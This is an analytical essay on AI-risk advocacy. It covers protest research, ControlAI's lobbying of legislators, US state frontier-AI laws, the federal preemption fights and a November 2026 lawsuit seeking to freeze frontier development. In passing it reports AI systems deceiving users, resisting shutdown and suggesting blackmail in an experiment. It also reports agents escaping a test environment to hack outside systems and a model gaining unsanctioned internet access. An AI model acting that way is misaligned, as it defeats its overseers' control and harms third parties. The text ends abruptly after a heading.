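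Protest seems to help get an issue onto the agenda. The Climate Emergency Fund's review cites several studies in which protests led to more congressional hearings or ministerial discussions, but some of the same researchers found little effect on the laws that passed. In McAdam and Su's study of the Vietnam War, large demonstrations led Congress to hold more votes on the war but did not make the outcomes more favourable to peace. Disruptive protests, many of which involved violence or property damage, made the outcomes more favourable to peace but seemed to slow the voting.

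The published record probably makes protest look more effective than it is. In *Protests* (2023), Cantoni, Kao and colleagues catalogued 1.2 million protest events in 218 countries and pointed out that scholars mostly study the large, successful ones. The Climate Emergency Fund cites a survey of research in which 50 of 54 movements had some positive effect on policy, but concedes that many of these were very large, such as the labour and civil rights movements. Researchers rarely publish journal articles about small protests that achieved nothing. Experiments have a related problem, because surprising results are easier to publish than null ones. The French finding of no radical flank effect came out as a preprint, while the positive results of Simpson and of Ostarek appeared in journals.

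### What carries over to AI

The finding most likely to apply to AI activism is that people generally dislike violence, which researchers have observed in dozens of countries and for many causes. None of them studied an attack on a company executive, though, and people may react differently to an attempted murder than to a riot. If anything, the public has less sympathy for a man who sets fire to a family's gate than for a crowd that turns violent.

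The evidence on disruption is harder to apply to AI. The best-documented benefit of disruption is attention, and extinction from AI was already a public issue by autumn 2026, so a blockade would add less than it would have in 2023. AI risk is also a technical subject. Only 17 people in 250 could explain a demand to stop new oil licences, so a blockade is unlikely to teach the public what recursive self-improvement is. A radical flank also needs a moderate group for people to prefer. About half of Britons already supported Friends of the Earth, but most have probably never heard of PauseAI.

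A handful of very rich companies develop frontier AI, so protesters have few targets. *Go Mobilize*, a study on the Effective Altruism Forum of the protests against genetically modified crops, found that small protests could get a lot of coverage and that sudden scandals helped turn Europe towards regulation. It suggested that campaigns aimed at AI companies were unlikely to stop development, because the developers care less about short-term profit than biotechnology firms did. The companies may be more vulnerable to pressure from their own staff, since skilled researchers are scarce and can resign. Google's Project Maven contract to analyse drone footage for the US military ended after employees protested.

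The Climate Emergency Fund's review also notes that movements struggle most with military matters and with issues where a lot of money or political power is at stake, and AI falls into both categories. Most of these campaigners want an international treaty, but the studies of votes and legislation each looked at protesters trying to move their own government. A successful march in London might change British policy, but none of this research shows whether it would change Chinese policy.

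### Studies of opposition to AI

Researchers have begun to study opposition to AI directly, though mostly without looking at protest. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43 cases in which people made a specific demand of a company or authority over its use of AI. In one, students forced the British government to withdraw an algorithm that assigned A-level grades. Success was often partial or reversible. Campaigns did better when people could point to a tangible harm and to whoever had caused it, when they built coalitions, and when a regulator could enforce the result. Campaigns about extinction can't easily point to a tangible harm, since nobody has suffered it yet. The sample consists of well-documented cases, so it can't show how often such campaigns succeed.

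Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities. In communities devoted to supporting, opposing or arguing about AI, 30% of posts were toxic, meaning rude or insulting enough to drive people away, against 4.4% in general AI communities. Hostility came from both sides, and two-thirds of the toxic posts in pro-AI communities attacked people who oppose AI. The researchers also identified 3,312 posts about taking action against AI, mostly to keep companies from training on people's work. People who wrote these posts were less likely to write toxic ones than others in the same community. This is mild evidence against the idea that people who post the most angrily are the most likely to act, but the actions had little to do with extinction and almost nothing to do with violence.

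Two surveys measured attitudes to AI, but neither shows how the public would react to a blockade. RAi UK (2026) asked 2,055 British adults in June about limiting or refusing AI in their own lives, and found them growing more cautious. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue, focusing on what people know and believe about its economic effects.

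The most relevant experiments tested messages about AI risks. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach and colleagues tested several risks on 1,063 people. Threats to jobs and children did most to make them want to act, and existential risk did least. Social Change Lab followed with a preregistered trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026, which the LessWrong essay describes. Participants read about one of several harms, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. Environmental damage scored 100 on the index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

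The index is probably a relative ranking, since the top harm scores exactly 100, so extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that only 14% of people would do something about it. The essay finds the same pattern in real life, comparing the 300 or so people at PauseAI's February march with the more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania, but marching takes much more time than signing a petition. Both experiments also came before September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher's warning about extinction brought PauseAI tens of thousands of British sign-ups within days. A warning from such a researcher may be more persuasive than a paragraph in a survey.

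Even if extinction is a poor recruiting message, talking about it may not make people less concerned about other problems. The essay cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, in which stories about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms.

Social Change Lab said in its funding bid that there was "virtually no empirical research" on how to mobilise people around AI governance. Funding applicants have a strong incentive to claim such a gap, and message tests have since filled part of it. But no published experiment seems to have shown people an AI protest and measured their reactions.

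Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give each of four groups real articles about a different event (the November rally at Anthropic, the blockade of its doors, the hunger strike or the firebombing of Altman's gate) and give a fifth group nothing. They could then ask all five groups about their support for a treaty and for PauseAI, and their willingness to write to a representative. To detect an effect as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found, they would need about 800 people in each group, or 4,000 in all, which is half the size of the French study.

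## ControlAI: taking extinction risk to legislators and mass audiences

ControlAI is a nonprofit based in Britain that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Its staff tell politicians plainly that AI could cause human extinction and ask them to take a public position on the risk. They don't march, block entrances or hold hunger strikes. In message tests, extinction had been one of the least effective arguments for getting the public to act, so ControlAI's approach depends on politicians responding differently when someone explains the danger to them in person.

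In its report on 2025, ControlAI (2026) described an awareness gap in which most people in power have never heard the argument about extinction risk from AI. It argued that once enough of them take superintelligence as seriously as nuclear war, a group of countries could ban it at home and negotiate a treaty with inspections and sanctions, as governments did for nuclear weapons. Fewer than 15 people worked on this in 2025, and only about three of them briefed British politicians.

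### From a cold email to a public commitment

The British campaign began in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament, so staff wrote to politicians to ask for meetings. García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with Parliament, describes these meetings in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She usually brought one colleague. Many politicians were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to do so. She gives every party the same message because she thinks a politician who catches her changing it will stop trusting her. One parliamentarian stopped her halfway through to ask what he or she could do about the problem, and she has since brought up next steps much earlier.

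The first step is to sign a short text, reproduced in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*. The text notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. García Martínez wants signatures to be public because anyone can check them, and because each one makes signing less risky for the next politician.

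Messages from voters are meant to make signing easier still. ControlAI's website has a tool for emailing representatives, much like the one PauseAI's volunteers use. By January 2026, more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had used ControlAI's tools to send over 160,000 messages.

### The British numbers as a funnel

The most detailed figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They declare this conflict of interest.

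| Stage of the UK campaign | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory briefings | 140 | February 2026 |
| Meetings of all kinds | over 160 | May 2026 |
| Politicians who signed the statement | 125 | May 2026 |
| MPs and peers who asked for a ban | over 70 | September 2026 |
| MPs who sponsored a shutdown amendment | 11 | March 2026 |
| Bans in force | 0 | December 2026 |

The rows count different people at different times, so dividing one by another doesn't give a success rate. ControlAI reports a rate of 48.5%, which covers only politicians who did not already support the campaign when their meeting began. Dividing the 125 signatures by the 160 meetings would give 78%. If each meeting had been with one politician who was not yet a supporter, about 78 would have signed as a result, and the other 47 or so would have signed by email or before their meeting.

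Few of those 47 signatures came from voters' emails alone. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails by May, and lgonza credits those emails with five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 sent. Word of mouth probably accounts for many of the rest. García Martínez recalls that the first ten supporters were the hardest to get, and that supporters began introducing her to colleagues after 40 or 50 had signed.

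She also writes that the message is spreading "faster and faster," but the rate of new signatures fell. The campaign took about a year to pass 100, or roughly eight a month, and another five months to reach 125, or about five a month. The most receptive politicians may have signed first, and the staff had also begun to spend time on debates and amendments.

A conversion rate of nearly half is impressive for such a strange subject, but it covers only people who had agreed to a meeting. About 59 of the 140 introductory briefings were with MPs or their staff, so about nine in ten MPs had not had one. Those who ignored the invitation were probably harder to persuade.

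### Whether signatures are cheap

Politicians sign many statements, and the demands in this one are modest. The sentence about extinction reports what other people have said. A Labour MP who signs is asking a Labour government to do what it promised. ControlAI wants a ban, but the statement doesn't mention one.

ControlAI answers that the signature begins a relationship. After the first meeting, staff return to ask for speeches, parliamentary questions and amendments. García Martínez says that as supporters' understanding grew, she was able to move on to the case for prohibition. More than 70 MPs and peers signed the September 2026 letter calling for a ban, which supports her account. A ban is a much more demanding request than the original statement, yet the number of signatories was not far short of the 93 members of the two Houses who had signed that statement by May.

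lgonza and the co-author compared the campaign with eight others and ranked it among the fastest. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, won over 246 MPs and peers in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI's rate is about 94 a year, but that includes members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Without them it is about 70. The comparison with Friends of the Earth's Big Ask is more sobering. That campaign started in 2005 with far more staff and a public that had already heard of climate change. A climate bill was in the government's programme within 18 months and became law in 2008.

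ControlAI also has little access to government ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI. British governments control most of Parliament's time, so a backbencher's support is worth much less than a minister's.

### Whether the word "extinction" puts politicians off

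When ControlAI first showed its statement to MPs and their staff, they all told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". She admits she sometimes believed them. She kept the word because leading experts used it to describe the danger, and she argues that campaigners should need a lot of evidence before giving up a central message. More than 100 politicians then signed, including a former minister for AI and a former defence secretary.

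This disproves the prediction she was given, but the message may still have put some politicians off. Those who find the subject absurd don't reply, and ControlAI can't know how many of them would have met someone with a milder message. There was already some irritation in Parliament. ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'* covered a 2024 House of Lords report that recommended more attention to AI's opportunities, and noted similar complaints about the Bletchley Park summit. A fair test would be to send two versions of the first email to randomly chosen politicians and compare the replies.

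### Paying video creators

ControlAI has had much more trouble reaching the public on its own. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* found that the videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. In 2025, ControlAI worked on 14 videos with creators who had more than 20 million subscribers between them.

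Other groups pay for similar work. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, including one who had previously made videos about romance novels. It required that 60% of what they made in that time deal with AI's effects on society.

View counts can include people who left after a few seconds or disagreed with the video. Even if all 30,000 people who contacted a politician through ControlAI had done so because of the video with 1.6 million views, that would be fewer than two people for every 100 views. Green himself told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us", but took the other views seriously.

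Critics see these payments as a way to manufacture public concern. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit concerned with AI and civil rights, says heavy funding of both camps has polarised the field and drawn attention away from present harms. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and chief executive, answers that the public knows too little about the risk and that people now get much of their information from creators.

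That is a reasonable defence of buying an audience, provided viewers know who paid. PauseAI's surge in sign-ups that September also suggests that much of the concern is real. The format is harder to defend, because sensational titles are a risk for a campaign that needs sceptical politicians to believe it. One of ControlAI's collaborations was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Drew Spartz, who makes his own videos about AI safety, said that his video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail was a flop at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

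### Canada and the United States

Ishual has done nearly all the briefing in Canada. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (2026), he writes that he used to be a safety scientist in Yoshua Bengio's group. Since July 2025 he has briefed more than 135 legislators, including over 100 of the country's roughly 335 MPs. More than 40 legislators now publicly support ControlAI's Canadian statement, which would be about 30% of those briefed if every supporter had a briefing first. ControlAI says its work led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence, where Miotti and Ishual testified alongside people from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute.

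The American campaign is at an earlier stage. Connor Leahy, who signed the 2023 pause letter, now directs it. With little more than one full-time employee there, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in over 90 congressional offices by spring 2026. *Superintelligent AI*, the front page of ControlAI's website, gives a total of more than 400 legislators briefed in Britain, Canada, the United States and Germany. It lists the number of supporters in Britain and Canada but not in the United States, so nobody outside the group can calculate what share of the American legislators it briefed became supporters.

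On 23 September, members of Congress unveiled a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The same day, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot". ControlAI has drafted its own American bill, but no known document connects it to Sanders's bill. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) linked the alarm in Congress that month to warnings from Anthropic insiders. Sanders had also appeared in a viral video about superhuman AI alongside Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a nonprofit other than ControlAI.

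### What reached Parliament

ControlAI says it led to two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. García Martínez writes only that peers raised superintelligence in two debates and had invited ControlAI to one of them. The invitation is evidence that peers were in contact with ControlAI, but it doesn't establish whose idea the debates were. In the second debate, on 29 January, a peer cited Mary Warnock's committee, which set a limit on embryo research before scientists could reach it (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

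December's debate in the Commons suggests that ControlAI should not get credit for everything. García Martínez counts MPs' calls for a prohibition that month among the signs of progress. But the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025) shows that the MP who opened the debate on 10 December thanked two people from PauseAI for their help.

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI's campaign, tabled an amendment, drafted with the group's input, to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and would require a report on possible causes of such an emergency, including superintelligence. The Commons had not considered it by early May.

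On 8 September Sobel introduced a full ban on superintelligent AI, the best-documented case of ControlAI's influence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* states that ControlAI drew up the bill. The wording is consistent with this, since ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would prohibit the "development, deployment, and operation" of such systems, the same three activities that Sobel's bill names.

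The bill is also very unlikely to become law. Sobel used a procedure that gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law, and bills introduced this way hardly ever pass without the government's help. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that the government called it the wrong approach. The second reading was set for 13 November. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, added that ministers were exploring narrower measures against national security risks. That was some movement from December 2025, when the campaign passed 100 supporters and the government's position was that existing rules were enough, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*.

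### The Prime Minister's statement of 30 November

In a letter that ControlAI published on 11 September, the 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, which is made up of MPs who chair other committees, that nations must "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans will always control AI. He warned that recursive self-improvement was bringing the world to a dangerous tipping point.

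The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles that he wants other countries to adopt:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

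Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during the G20 presidency, and he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The announcement contains no ban and doesn't mention ControlAI. It includes a promise to pass the cybersecurity bill that Sobel had tried to amend, but the government's own planned amendment is about whether the rules should cover public services.

In the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham also attributed his intervention to the government's AI Security Institute, other leaders, and the AI companies, some of which had told him that intervention was needed. The institute had written to him the day before that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He also cited a sharp rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Liam Byrne, the MP questioning him, said the principles echoed a report his own committee had published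 two weeks earlier.

ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office by May, and its letter had asked for much the same use of the G20. The group may have helped to make the subject respectable among MPs, but Burnham's account doesn't show that it changed his mind. ControlAI can still use his first principle, that humans must always stay in control, to argue against building superintelligence. Sobel claimed in PoliticsHome that nobody will control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. If that is right, Burnham's principle already forbids building one. He has not said whether he accepts that conclusion.

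## Laws and lawsuits: from a vetoed California bill to statutes in force

Three American states have passed laws on catastrophic risk from AI, though no country has adopted the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The three laws derive from SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. They require the largest AI companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but none lets state officials block a dangerous model.

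### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, the legislator who carries a bill is called its author, and its sponsors are outside groups that promote it and often help write it. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the economic policy group Economic Security California Action, the youth group Encode Justice, and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The Center had published its one-sentence statement on extinction eight months before the bill was introduced.

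The first version of the bill was the most ambitious. Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes a "positive safety determination", which a developer could make only if it reasonably believed that a model had no hazardous capability and did not come close to having one. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) adds that the bill placed duties on companies that supply computing power and created a state body to oversee the most powerful models.

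In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis with a letter in which current and former employees of frontier developers warned of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction."

The version that the legislature passed in August covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Their developers would have had to:

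- write a safety plan and follow it;
- keep the ability to shut the model down completely;
- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparably severe harm;
- hire an outside auditor every year;
- report safety incidents within 72 hours.

*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI laws, also lists an oversight board and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster.

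The Senate first approved the bill by 32 votes to 1. Serious opposition came over the summer from OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Californian Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. They argued that developers should not be held responsible for what other people did with their models, that the bill would lead companies to stop releasing models openly, and that Congress should make such rules. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill.

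Both sides commissioned polls on the bill. A poll for the Center for AI Safety found 77% support among Californians. One for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% support, using a question that included a warning about heavy fines for small startups. Few voters had strong views on a technical bill, so the wording probably affected the results more than their existing opinions did.

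In August, Wiener dropped a proposed state agency from the bill and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had asked for changes of this kind, and Dario Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. The bill passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and returned to the Senate, which approved the amended text 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

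Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a law that also applies only to the largest models and puts its main duties on the richest companies. His stated objection therefore doesn't explain the two decisions very well, and the better explanation is probably that the second law demanded much less of the companies.

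### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a policy framework, and they published their final report in June 2025. Wiener expanded SB 53, a bill he had already introduced that year. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quoted his new pitch to "boost transparency" and "advance an industrial policy for AI." The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the expanded bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch."

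Economic Security California Action and Encode also sponsored the new bill, SB 53, but the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm as the third sponsor, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The companies were less united this time. Anthropic supported the bill early, although it would have preferred a federal law, according to Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. He called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

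### New York and Illinois

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, written by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. That version resembled SB 1047 and would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill if the legislature promises to amend it afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on these terms in December 2025. She complained in a memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that the act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought it close to SB 53. Advocates therefore had to keep bargaining for nine months after both houses passed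 the stricter text.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* found that the final law had lower fines than the original proposal and no outside audits or whistleblower protections. The law kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office with rulemaking power in the state's Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, lists this office among the main differences from California's law.

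Illinois then restored the audit requirement in SB 315, which its House passed unanimously on 27 May 2026 (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*) and Governor JB Pritzker signed in July. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026) of Capitol News Illinois. A company can hardly avoid all three, so their rules can serve as a national standard until Congress sets one.

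| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | Model with over $100m of training compute | Frontier developer with annual revenue over $500m | Frontier developer with annual revenue over $500m | Frontier developer with annual revenue over $500m |
| Main duties | Safety plan, shutdown capability, no unreasonably risky release, yearly audit | Published safety framework, transparency reports, whistleblower protection | Published safety framework, transparency reports | Published safety framework, whistleblower protection, yearly audit |
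| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m |
| Start | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |

### What the advocates gave up

Advocates' largest concession was giving up the duty to hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under SB 1047, a company could have broken the law by releasing such a model even if its paperwork was in order. Under the later laws, a company must describe how it judges the risk and then follow that description. Advocates also gave up the shutdown requirement and fines that grew with the size of the model. For the cheapest model covered by SB 1047, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been about $10 million, ten times the figure in the later laws.

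They kept written safety plans, incident reports and, in California and Illinois, protection for employees who warn of dangers. They also kept SB 1047's premise that governments should regulate some AI systems because of disasters that haven't happened yet. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the Illinois law defines catastrophic risk to include mass casualties caused by a model that escapes its developer's control.

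Most of these concessions came late, through amendments that few voters heard about. An advocate who wants to influence late amendments has to know the bill's text well enough to say within hours which words matter. Legislators' offices need the same expertise, which is one reason funders pay for fellowships that place AI specialists in government.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Allies of the companies that had lobbied against the state bills also committed money to elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future supports one national framework instead of many state laws. Its first announced target was Bores,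 who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Meta set up its own political committees.

On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That was about a fifth of Leading the Future's opening commitments. Both figures cover only the money available early in the campaign.

Democrats won back Congress in November. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that the party was stressing the need to regulate AI. But voters had many other reasons for their choice, so the result is weak evidence of what either side's money achieved.

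### Federal override

Congress can override state laws by passing its own law on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. AI companies say they need this because fifty sets of rules would be unworkable. Safety advocates fear that Congress would cancel the state laws and put little in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

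President Trump tried to limit state laws by executive order shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out that the order could not override those laws without further action by federal agencies or the courts.

The next attempt offered advocates audits in return. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group also objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

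In July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from that draft. It would set uniform national standards, with duties that vary by the developer's size, including independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

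The bargain is difficult for safety advocates to judge. National audits would go further than anything in force in California. But advocates have won all their laws so far in the states, and a three-year freeze would close that route just as AI was advancing fastest. For anyone who expects superintelligence within five years, the freeze would take up most of the remaining time.

### Anthropic's draft bill

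On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The draft would also override some state laws.

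The figures of $1 billion and 50 people come from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the disasters that a company must plan for. Anthropic's draft instead makes them part of a threshold that the government must meet before it can act. The word "imminent" makes that threshold harder to meet, much as the need to show an emergency made Wynd Kaufmyn's necessity defence harder to establish.

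Independent evaluators would check the companies and their models, and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The companies could pay the evaluators the way they pay financial auditors, with a fee that does not depend on the results. That condition would prevent an outright bribe, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

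Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. The second claim depends on the government's existing powers. The government had banned Anthropic's Fable model earlier in the year without any such statute, so a law that listed the only permitted grounds for a ban could well restrict it. But a power written into law would be harder to abandon than an improvised ban, and no state law includes such a power.

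Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating since June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to rewrite the wording on state laws after safety advocates protested. The affair badly undermined Anthropic's claim that a safety-minded company at the frontier would use its influence to get strong laws. A month later, critics listed the company's lobbying as one of three charges in their statement against its public offering.

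### The lawsuit of 12 November 2026

On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They are seeking an order that would stop the companies from developing more advanced models, a restriction no legislature has imposed. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, leads their legal team.

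They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

1. Recursive self-improvement.
2. Developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence.
3. Deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks.
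4. Deploying systems that hack other people's computers.
5. Deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms the health or property of many people.

Much of the evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from the defendants. The complaint cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly," Musk's remark about "civilization destruction," and Sam Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world. It pairs these warnings with incidents from 2026. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked an outside platform, and the company took days to notice. Other AI agents allegedly broke into an Australian government health database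 and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

To sue under this law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property. The nonprofits claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), so the suit may meet this first requirement.

The hacking claim looks the strongest, since breaking into computers is already illegal and there are specific incidents to cite. But a judge who accepted it might order the companies only to contain their agents, which is far short of a freeze. The claims about self-improvement and superintelligence would justify a freeze, but no statute forbids either, and a judge may be reluctant to go further than California's legislature, which has so far chosen to regulate frontier AI mainly by disclosure. Lawyers interviewed for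 Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* in September were already sceptical that anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster before it happened.

No defendant had filed a response by 13 November, and no ruling has become public since. Even a complete victory would bind only the companies named in the suit, leaving developers in China free to continue.

Other plaintiffs have asked for narrower orders. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight states sued the company in October to stop it from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models around the time of Florida's request, but later said it did so because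 a research model had gained limited internet access. The pause is therefore poor evidence that Florida's lawsuit worked.

In September, by contrast, the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described an antitrust complaint alleging that the four companies had unlawfully coordinated to slow AI down, harming paying subscribers. Whatever its merits, the complaint gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise against a joint pause, and it strengthens the case for a statute that would require or allow one.

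### Whether the laws would stop a dangerous system

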